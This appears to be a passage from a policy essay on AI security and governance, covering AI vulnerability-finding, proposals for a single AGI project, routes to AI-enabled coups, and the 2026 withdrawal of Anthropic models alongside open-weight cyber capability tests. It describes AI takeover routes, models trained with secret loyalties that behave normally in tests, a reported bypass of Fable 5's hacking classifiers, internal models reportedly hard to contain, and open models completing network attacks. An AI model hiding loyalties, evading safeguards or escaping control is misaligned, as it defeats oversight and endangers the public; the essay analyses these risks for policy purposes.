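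Software usually does well on this test. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and many computers install it automatically. Other fields do worse. In 2003 a researcher showed how to make a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the lock system. The design of a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a bomb but does not help its neighbours defend against one. Some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and HIV still had no vaccine when Shevlane and Dafoe wrote. Even the fastest Covid-19 vaccines took most of a year to reach the public, and health workers then had to vaccinate people one at a time.

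AI can also exploit human habits that no software update can change, such as recognizing people by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone.

They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They did not weigh this against the other benefits of open science. They also rejected the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing, arguing that researchers should ask what decision they would want their whole field to make. Asking this would also account for the many small increases in risk that Wallace and colleagues warned about.

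Most of what Buterin wants to publish passes the test much more easily than the weights of a general-purpose model do. The design of an air filter or a mask, for example, helps almost nobody spread a disease.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Even software may favour defence less than it seemed to in 2019. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a flaw is harmless as soon as the defender finds it, but in practice attackers can still exploit it until someone fixes it.

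Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give selected organizations access to its Mythos model so that they could find flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and reports what it finds to each program's maintainers. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported an analysis by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. Anthropic had counted 37,966 findings by November 2. Its public ledger contained 5,276 separate flaws, excluding duplicates and withdrawn reports. Of these, Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed, had reported 4,866 to maintainers but not yet marked them as fixed, and had not yet reported the other 193. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that the number of findings had grown by 11,813 since September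 8, and the number of fixes by 15.

These figures make the repairs look worse than they are. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared them with Anthropic's summary, which counts 629 flaws that maintainers have published a fix for, whether or not they answered the report. Flaws that companies such as Microsoft find and fix in their own products do not appear. Many of the reports are also recent. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. But even 629 is only about one in eight of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic says it has reported.

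To see what this does to the model, suppose the defender fixes only a share f of the flaws it finds. The number open to attack is then 100 · x · (1 − f·x):

| Share of flaws each side finds | Defender fixes all it finds | Fixes half | Fixes one in eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 38 | 47 |
| 90% | 9 | 50 | 80 |

If defenders fix no more than half of the flaws they find, better tools for both sides never start to favour them. This is a serious problem for Buterin's premise because the tools are improving very fast. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the flaws in one benchmark at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026.

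The last column of the table probably exaggerates the present danger, since many of the reported flaws are minor or not real. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had examined when Poireault wrote, 19 were not security flaws and six were of low severity. VulnCheck has linked 442 published flaws to Anthropic and knows of only two that have been used in attacks. That is reassuring about those 442, but much less so about flaws that nobody has fixed or published.

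Poor reports also make the repair problem worse, because an expert has to spend time rejecting each one. Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of its first 29,000 candidates by October and called human capacity the bottleneck. It has since sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them, so these maintainers, who are often volunteers, now do part of the reviewing.

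The number of duplicates in the ledger also rose from two to more than 1,600 in two months. Garrity had warned that the longer a known flaw goes unfixed, the more likely somebody else is to discover it. Some duplicates may be flaws that Anthropic found twice. But if Garrity is right, attackers' and defenders' discoveries overlap, which is good for the defender in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. When many repairs are waiting, however, the overlap is bad for the defender, because attackers are likely to discover flaws that the defender knows about but has not yet fixed.

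*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) supports spending more on repair. In its model, a defender can spend extra money on finding flaws, on faster response and repair, or on both. When attacks are very cheap, the best plan puts all the extra money into response and repair. This plan shortens the expected time that an attacker controls a system by about 60% and cuts the defender's total costs by nearly 40%, compared with a plan that can spend extra money only on finding flaws.

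AI might do the repairs too, but it was not yet reliable at this in mid-2026. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious, complicated flaws under various conditions. The models seldom closed every route to an attack without changing how the program behaved. Six hard cases are weak evidence about ordinary repairs, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. If AI becomes as good at repairing software as it is at finding flaws, the first column of the table becomes realistic again.

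A patch also protects only those who install it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result matters only if companies invest in defence, and raises concerns about organizations that lag behind. Buterin's proposal to hold people liable for equipment that an AI takes over would put pressure on those organizations.

Buterin proposes to help the maintainers in a different way, by funding them. He observed in 2025 that donors tend to overlook software that many other programs depend on but few users ever see. Under a system he calls "deep funding", human jurors judge which of two projects contributed more to a result, AI models extend those judgements to thousands of other projects, and the money is divided accordingly. Nobody has shown that this would clear a backlog like Glasswing's, but it is meant to fund the people who would have to do the work.

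### Where better defence may not be enough

Research meant for defence can help attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of tools that find software flaws. It also cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. Buterin conceded in 2023 that some technologies are hard to classify, but argued that unclear cases at the edges do not refute the principle. He is right about air filters, but a model that finds software flaws is a central case because it is among the most useful tools for both attackers and defenders.

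Having a better model than the attacker may not protect defenders against biological attacks. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model designed. If no cure exists, a lead of four months or four years makes no difference. Buterin's best reply is again protection that needs no cure, such as clean air and good masks, but people would have to put it in place before an attack.

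Buterin's proposal has more difficulty with loss of control. He lists three ways an AI might take over the world, by hacking computers, releasing a plague or persuading people, and matches each with a type of defence. These defences might well stop an AI only slightly more capable than people. But in 2023 he had already granted that people with ordinary tools could not compete with an AI that thinks a thousand times faster. His long-term answer was to join human minds to AI, first through devices that connect the brain to a computer and eventually perhaps by copying minds into computers. Such technology looks much further away than AGI, so the researchers' point about short timelines applies to it even more strongly. Until it exists, Buterin's main protection against a runaway superintelligence is the emergency brake, which only governments acting together could install.

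## The proposal for a single AGI project

Buterin would give international bodies the power to stop large-scale AI but not to build it. Others think a single organization should build AGI, because they doubt that a dozen competing developers can all be careful and secure. They disagree among themselves about who should run the project and how fast it should go.

### From a world consortium to a national race

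In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a laboratory, founded by treaty, that would be the only place in the world allowed to train advanced AI. Member states would require cloud companies to refuse any other training run above 10²⁴ operations, and would later track AI chips and control their export. That limit would be strict by today's standards, since the 512 chips that trained A.X K2 in 70 days could probably reach it in about a month.

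Hausenloy and colleagues mainly feared loss of control. MAGIC's researchers would first try to build provably safe models about as capable as existing ones, and only then move slowly to more capable ones. If they could not prove a system safe, they would stop and wait. The Singularity Institute wanted much the same standard in 2010, and Goertzel's objection that nobody can supply such a proof still applies. But a monopoly would at least be free to wait. For the same reason, *Taking control* (2023), which Miotti wrote with Akash Wasil, combines the consortium with a worldwide cap on computing power. Hausenloy and colleagues did not discuss whether governments would agree to any of this.

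In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the American government would take charge of AGI development. He expected the leading laboratories to merge, more or less voluntarily, into a national effort he called "The Project" by 2027 or 2028. The companies might work for the Defense Department much as Boeing does. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and allied democracies would contribute scientists and chips. He presented this mainly as a forecast, though he also thought it was the only sane option.

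Five months later, the idea became official advice from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress on the risks of trade with China. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. Leading AI, cloud and data center companies would get multiyear contracts, and suppliers would have to give AI equipment the highest defense priority. One commissioner, Michael Kuiken, told Axios (2025) that it was critical for the United States to move first, and that the Commission had mostly left the details to the executive branch.

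Despite its name, this program might not be a single project, since several competing companies could hold such contracts. The recommendation also contains no argument about theft or safety. The Commission wanted the government to fund a faster race, whereas MAGIC would concentrate development to remove the need for one. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, agreed that American leadership in AGI was vital, but preferred the Apollo program as a model because it involved the whole of society. As of December 2026, the leading American laboratories are still separate companies, though Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed.

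### The reasons for merging

Aschenbrenner expected a year or so in which AI would improve itself very quickly. Someone would then have to decide, on ambiguous evidence, whether to delay the next training run by three months. A company that delays alone may lose its place to a rival, but a merged project could use some of its lead to work on safety without needing anyone else's agreement. Armstrong and colleagues had favoured merging teams for a similar reason. Aschenbrenner doubted that regulation could achieve the same result, because officials take years to agree on standards and the situation would change every week.

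He thought security alone was enough to justify a government project. Spies who copied the weights of a superintelligence could skip all the precautions its developer took. He believed a private company probably could not withstand Chinese intelligence if China made stealing the weights its top priority. Protecting them would require vetting researchers to an extreme degree, monitoring them constantly, having them work in rooms built for handling secrets, and physically defending the data centers.

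He opposed publishing the weights of the best models for the same reason, since China could run an American superintelligence on more chips and with less caution. He was happy for developers to release models a couple of years behind the best. The best open-weight models now trail by much less than that, so his compromise would require developers to wait longer than they do now before releasing them.

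A merger also leaves spies with fewer targets. Suppose they have a 20% chance each year of stealing the weights from any one company. With three companies of similar ability, the chance that they succeed at least once is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. A single project with the same security would reduce that to 20%. Spies might try harder to rob it because it would be a more valuable target, but it would still be safer unless their extra effort raised the chance above 49%. The government could instead help all three companies improve their security. If that reduced the chance at each one to 7%, the total would again be about 20%, and a merger would have no advantage over this option in preventing theft.

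Both sides cite the Manhattan Project. Hausenloy and colleagues note that the American military kept its nature secret even though 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. Katzke and Futerman (2024) reply in *The Manhattan Trap* that key information still reached the Soviet Union. According to Aschenbrenner, Congress and even the vice president did not know about the project. The secrecy was thus more effective at preventing oversight than at keeping information from the Soviet Union, and an AGI project could easily repeat this. Aschenbrenner wants the Senate to confirm an AGI project's most important officials. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which draws on interviews with over 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals and laboratory executives, warns that such a project would be hard to set up and secure.

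Aschenbrenner's remaining reason is that the chief executive of a company with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, and would not need the employees' help because AI would have replaced most of them. The American military could already seize power, he wrote, but courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders prevent it. Nobody tries to restrain the military by giving private companies nuclear weapons. The institutions that do restrain it have lasted for centuries, while the laboratories' special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested". For example, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days.

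Aschenbrenner is right to worry about chief executives, but his argument for government control is weaker. If AI can replace a company's staff, it can also replace the generals he relies on to refuse orders. He conceded that hardly anyone had worked out what checks and balances The Project would need, and he was not confident that the government would run it competently.

### Forethought's comparison of one project with several

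*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, weighs these reasons more carefully than the proposals do. Hadshar and Davidson, who call it a rough research note, compare a single Western project with several on racing, concentration of power and security.

A merger would end competition between Western companies, but Hadshar and Davidson expect only a modest gain from this, because teams inside one project can still race each other and regulation could slow several companies down. Companies also compete to look responsible, by publishing safety research or exposing faults in rivals' systems, and a monopoly has less reason to do so. Amodei's story about recruits making other companies more interested in a responsible practice is an example of such competition. There has been less progress on regulation so far. In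 July 2026, employees of the leading companies were still asking the government to help build the tools for a slowdown.

The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling the West's chips should speed up Western AI development, and a larger lead would give the West more time to slow down between human-level AI and superintelligence, when Hadshar and Davidson think safety work is most valuable. But China might merge its own projects in response, and might do so more efficiently. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas might also slow the American project. And a government that has justified a merger as the way to beat China may find it politically hard to pause, however large its lead.

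Forethought agrees that a single project would probably be harder to steal from, because it would have more money and closer help from the government. But it would also attract more serious and earlier attacks, and a very large project would have more people and buildings to protect than several small ones. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a merger is more likely to keep the model weights from minor states and criminals than from China, which has the skill to steal them and the strongest motive. This undercuts Aschenbrenner's main argument, because he worried most about theft by China.

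They are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. Fewer outsiders would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose wrongdoing. The project would not need to sell its best systems to keep up with competitors, so everyone else would have less capable AI. It would also be closer to the government, because a president can be closely involved with one project but not with five. Rules could reduce all these effects, for instance by letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them. But the project would have no competitors to lose customers to, so it would sell access only as long as somebody could make it obey the rules.

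Mainly because of this danger, Hadshar and Davidson guess that centralization would do more harm than good. They are more confident that nobody should be very sure it would do more good than harm. Centralization could still be better if only a single project can be secure enough, if regulation of several companies is very unlikely to work, or if China lacks the chips to respond. Their judgement also depends on the chance of disaster from misaligned AI, which they put below 10%, lower than many others do. If the chance is 50%, a merger that reduced it by a tenth would bring it down to 45%, which could justify some added risk of tyranny. If the chance is 5%, the same merger would bring it down only to 4.5%.

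They also reject the claim that a merger is inevitable. Training may become too expensive for most developers, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can share the revenue and both cover their costs. A government can also control companies without merging them, as the US government did when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026.

One project might still win outright if AI took over AI research and the leader pulled so far ahead that nobody could resist it. To prevent this, Forethought suggests making the leader sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. Effective computing power counts better algorithms as well as more chips. If it grows tenfold in a month rather than a year, the rivals are about a month behind instead of a year, but the gap in computing power is still tenfold.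 The rule would thus limit the leader's advantage even during very fast progress. The drawback is that the weights of nearly the best models would sit in several companies' data centers, where spies would have more chances to steal them.

### Why a national race may defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, the two premises usually used to justify a country's racing to superintelligence, and argue that these same premises make racing a bad idea.

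- Superintelligence gives the first state that builds it a decisive military advantage, meaning that it could defeat any other state, including a nuclear power.
- States understand this, and care most about their own survival.

The advantage would have to come suddenly, because otherwise rivals could build similar systems and stay roughly level. It would also have to stop a nuclear power from retaliating. But a state that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a strong reason to attack first. China or Russia might strike American data centers or chip factories, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war limited. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to lead to war.

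Katzke and Futerman identify three conditions under which the United States could avoid this danger, and find none satisfactory. First, its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have no one to race. Second, it might hide its progress, but outsiders can monitor the construction, electricity use and supply chains of such a large project. Third, China might be confident enough of winning that it sees no need to attack, but this would require a race so close that nobody has time for safety.

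This argument uses Aschenbrenner's case for security against the project. If spies can steal the project's work, China keeps pace and the United States gains little from racing, but if they can't, China has more reason to attack the project. Concentrating the work at a few heavily guarded sites would also make it easier to destroy in one attack.

A country that avoids war would still have to control an AI that can defeat every army, which is the worst kind to lose control of. The AI would also probably have improved very quickly, so a method that controlled one version might fail on the next before researchers could replace it. If the country keeps control, whoever commands the system could probably overpower the country's own institutions too. Advocates of an American project usually want to protect liberal democracy from China, but the project's success might destroy liberal democracy instead.

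A state might still race because it fears that its rival will. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead. Holding back would be the better choice if an agreement could reduce the 20% to below 10%. It would also be better if the United States counted the other dangers of going ahead. With a further 15% chance of war or a coup, the total risk from going ahead is 1 − 0.9 × 0.85, or 23.5%, which is higher than the 20% risk from holding back.

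They describe such a race as a "trust dilemma", in which each state would rather hold back if it expects the other to do so. Their illustrative payoffs to each state are:

| | If the other state holds back | If the other state races |
|---|---|---|
| Holding back | 10 | 0 |
| Racing | 2 | 1 |

If p is the chance that the other state holds back, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better whenever p is greater than 1/9. An agreement could therefore work even if inspectors could not verify it very reliably.

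The low value of 2 for winning the race alone matters a great deal. If a state values victory at 9, it needs to be more than 50% sure that the other is holding back before it will hold back too. If it values victory above 10, it will race whatever it expects the other to do, and the situation becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman quote a 2024 essay in which Amodei hoped that democracies would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and bring about an "eternal 1991". A government that believed this would not accept Katzke and Futerman's numbers. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

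Verification may be harder than Katzke and Futerman expect. They argue that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI because it needs the very largest data centers, and that no economy depends on superintelligence yet. They concede that the distinction could become harder to make if developers learn to train such systems at many separate sites or with far fewer chips. But companies already use the largest data centers to train models for ordinary customers, so inspectors would have to predict what a model will be able to do while it is still being trained.

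Their argument applies just as much to several American companies racing China as to a merged project, so it does not show that a country should keep its developers separate. It applies less to MAGIC, because China would have less reason to attack a project it belonged to. But MAGIC would have the main danger of any singleton, which is that it could become a tyranny with no outside opponent.

### Routes to a coup

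In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and Lukas Finnveden examined how a small group could use control of AI to gain control of a country. They identified three ways AI could remove the need for other people's cooperation.

The simplest way for a head of state to seize power with AI is to replace soldiers, police and officials with systems that openly obey whoever is in charge. Orders would come down the usual chain of command, and nobody would be left to refuse an illegal one. Having more developers does little to prevent this, because if one company won't supply an obedient army, the government can buy from another or compel the first. A better protection is a law requiring military and government AI to refuse to help anyone seize power, with tests to confirm that it does. Legislators and courts would have to establish this before AI replaced the people who could enforce it against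 the head of state.

An executive, a rogue employee or a foreign spy might also give a model a secret loyalty, training it to serve one person while behaving normally in tests. If AI systems then did most of the work of building their successors, they could pass the loyalty on until it reached the systems that run an army. With more developers, there would be more independent experts who might detect this, but also more places where somebody could do it. Suppose each developer's system has a 2% chance of a secret loyalty, so that an army relying on one system faces a 2% risk. If the army uses three systems, and any one of them could carry out a coup alone, the risk is almost 6%. If every major action needs the agreement of two of the three, the chance that at least two have secret loyalties is only about 0.1%, provided the loyalties are independent. Having several developers protects a country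 from secret loyalties only if its army requires their systems to check one another.

Additional developers would be most effective at blocking takeovers that rely on exclusive access. The leaders of a project with sole access to a model could use it, perhaps running millions of copies, to plan a takeover, break into military computers and design weapons. If two or three other developers had similar models, they could recognize the attempt and help defend against it. They would have to be close behind the project and independent of the plotters. Companies under one president's command would not be independent if the president were involved in the plot.

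A single national project would make all three routes easier for the same small group, because the people who control the best AI would also be close to those who control the army. Aschenbrenner feared a coup by a chief executive. The national project he proposed would make that less likely, but it could make a coup by a head of state more likely.

In his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology", Amodei acknowledged the danger from AI companies such as his own. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. After discussing authoritarian governments, Amodei wrote that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves" (quoted in Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). These companies control large data centers, know best how to use their models, and in some cases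 could influence tens or hundreds of millions of users every day. He asked for close scrutiny of how they are governed. This is a fair request, but outsiders can't scrutinize what they don't know about, and they know least about the models a company has not released.

### Stronger models behind closed doors

Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* on November 24 that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and have found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Mills's sources were more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Many employees no longer believe that these models can be released safely. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal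 use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold models back.

These accounts are anonymous, and "far more powerful" doesn't specify the size of the gap. But even a modest gap puts everyone else further behind. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail publicly available closed models by about four months. If a company's best internal model is three months ahead of its best public one, people who rely on open weights are about seven months behind the company's own staff.

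Keeping a dangerous model internal protects the public from terrorists and criminals who would misuse it, but creates the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues warned about. It also weakens one of Forethought's arguments for having several projects. Hadshar and Davidson expected competition to push companies into selling their best systems, but competition won't give the public access if every company decides those systems are too dangerous to sell. The companies could still check one another if their internal models were about equally strong, but nobody outside could tell whether they were.

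A company can reduce this problem without releasing a model to everyone. Davidson and colleagues recommended that developers be open about what their systems can do and share powerful capabilities with several independent groups. For example, outside inspectors could test an internal model, and a court or legislature could use it to examine the government's AI. Each additional group makes a leak somewhat more likely, but sharing this way exposes the model far less than publishing its weights would.

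### Several projects under shared rules

Some designs concentrate only part of the work. Forethought suggests a central project restricted to pre-training and safety testing. It would have to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. This would end the domestic race at the most expensive stage of development and still give the public access to good AI. But the project's staff would have the newest models first, and a secret loyalty planted during pre-training could reach every company's products.

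Forethought also suggests keeping several projects but requiring a central body's permission before any of them trains a significantly more capable AI. If the body makes all of them wait, no company falls behind its competitors by being careful. The body could stop AI without owning one, like the signatories of Buterin's emergency brake. It could still abuse its power by favouring one company, and the design does less than a merger to prevent theft. This approach still seems better than a merger, because governments can strengthen security at several companies more easily than they can restore competition after a merger.

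It does not solve the problem of a government that commands every company. Solving that would require projects in different countries. Hausenloy and colleagues mention a version of MAGIC with fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each free to choose its own research. They thought a variety of approaches would probably speed up safety research but somewhat weaken security and control. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, proposed a similar network in the *Journal of Democracy* in 2023, with publicly funded laboratories in several democracies developing defences against rogue AI. If one government became authoritarian, the others could continue the work and resist it.

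This arrangement fits the earlier calculation, in which the first few rivals provide most of the protection against a takeover, but it increases the risk of theft. The laboratories would also need computing power that no single government could switch off. Five American companies own most of the world's supply, so a network that rented from them would depend on the United States, however many countries it included.

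Governments would also have to agree on how to divide the votes. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which the group describes as work in progress, considers how to design a project that governments might join, and includes a draft treaty in plain English. One of its models is Intelsat, an international consortium that began running communications satellites in the 1960s. Members' votes depended on how much they had invested, and the United States at first had a majority. A project modeled on Intelsat would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure instead of a weapon or a science project. The United States is more likely to join a body it can lead, but a body in which it always has a majority would do little to restrain it.

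A coalition of democracies led by the United States would exclude China, which would have as much reason to attack it as to attack a purely American project. If China joined, its scientists might learn enough to build a superintelligence at home. Hausenloy and colleagues recognized this conflict between inclusion and security, and proposed letting every country join the moratorium but only a few people take part in the most advanced research. A country that joined the moratorium but had no place in the laboratory would have to trust its rivals not to use what they built there against it.

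## The withdrawn Anthropic models and the Chinese open weights of 2026

On June 12, 2026, the American government needed only a letter to make Anthropic withdraw its two strongest models. Less than three months later, the Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, released a model that came close to Anthropic's best hacking model of that April. No government can withdraw Z.ai's model, because the company published its weights.

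### The order of June 12

Anthropic had released the two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on June 9. They were the same system with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, but smaller AI programs called classifiers checked each conversation and blocked requests that looked like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing for defensive work.

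According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government had not published the order's text.

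According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government let a group of American organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned to customers worldwide on July 1, after 19 days.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had reported a way to get Fable 5 to point out flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic repeated the work with other models. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, and all eight it tested could write the same demonstration, including a Moonshot model that the order did not cover. If these results are right, the bypass gave attackers nothing new and so fails the marginal-risk test that Kapoor and colleagues proposed. Anthropic was judging its own product, but the government has published no contrary evidence.

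The episode gives some support to critics of open weights, because a developer that has published a model's weights can't withdraw the model and add safeguards before releasing it again. Anthropic shut off a model within hours, trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, and put the model back. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests.

Advocates of decentralization can instead point out that officials used one letter, with no public explanation, to take away a product that Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Howard had expected a licensing board to become dangerously powerful, and these officials had much of that power without a board. The order also left the weights with Anthropic, so withdrawals of this kind widen the gap between a developer and everybody else. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block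 unsafe releases, but under a law that sets out a fair and transparent procedure.

### GLM-5.2 and the capability lag

Z.ai gave paying subscribers access to its GLM-5.2 model on June 13, the day after the order, and published the weights on June 16, according to the web page *GLM-5.2*. Z.ai must have planned the release well before the order, but the timing showed the limits of American control, since an export order can shut down a service run by an American company but cannot recall weights that a company in Beijing has published.

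GLM-5.2 was no substitute for the models that Anthropic had withdrawn. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, tested it on ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that it scored 21%, compared with 41% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57% for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to its Glasswing partners in April. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at its release. It rated GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, from February, and about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, from the previous December.

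The risk of misuse, though, depends less on the best model in existence than on the best one an attacker can use. CAISI had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, and the public can't do that. GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious requests in CAISI's tests, but it refused none of ten tasks that asked it to develop an attack without saying why. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its hacking or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

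The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has measured how long attackers must wait for such a model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short hacking tasks, the easiest solvable by a technically minded beginner and the hardest requiring ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The second was a simulated attack on a company network. The main simulation, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Each model tried it ten times, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

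AISI then looked for the earlier closed model that had done about as well:

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

AISI put the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open models released between January and September 2025. That estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than it fits DeepSeek's V4-Pro. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was already seven months old and had not been among the best hacking models when it came out. V4-Pro's lag on that test was therefore longer than seven months.

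The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full attempt at the network cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. For $1,000, an attacker could make about 12 attempts with Claude, 22 with GLM-5.2 or 840 with V4-Pro. Lower prices make it practical to attack many targets at once, although extra attempts help little if the model always gets stuck at the same point.

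AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it did not try to tune them for the tests. It also considers the network results weaker evidence than the short-task results, since it has few such networks and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. The networks have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The measurements cover only hacking, so we can't infer from them how far open models trail in biology.

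A larger uncertainty was whether the lag would last. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the biggest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen. GLM-5.2 had matched a model from before those jumps, and AISI said it could not predict from its results whether open models would make similar ones.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16 and its weights on July 27. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, noted that the licence was more restrictive than earlier ones. Businesses that sell access to models and take in more than $20 million a year must make a separate agreement with Moonshot. This requirement may restrain cloud companies, but it would do little to restrain criminals.

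The British and American institutes tested the model together before its weights came out. These results are from UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) and, for GLM-5.2's failure to gain full control, The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*:

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best American models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
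| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws it turned into full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Steps completed in the simulated network attack | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the network attack, and it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The two most reliable American models did so six and seven times. At Kimi K3's success rate, an attacker who tried 20 networks like this one would have an 88% chance of taking over at least one, if the attempts were independent. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once somebody has given it a way in.

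Kimi K3 was much closer to the American models in general ability than in hacking. The Decoder suggests that this may be because Moonshot trained it on the outputs of Claude models, a practice called distillation. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so a model that learned from Claude's answers would have seen few examples of hacking. This explanation is plausible but unproven. Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, but Fable 5 had been available for only 18 days in total when Kimi K3 appeared, so it could have contributed only to the last part of the training. If The Decoder is right, safeguards on a closed model also protect the public by keeping dangerous skills out of models distilled from it. That protection fails once a developer teaches its model hacking directly, as Z.ai did a few weeks later.

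### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

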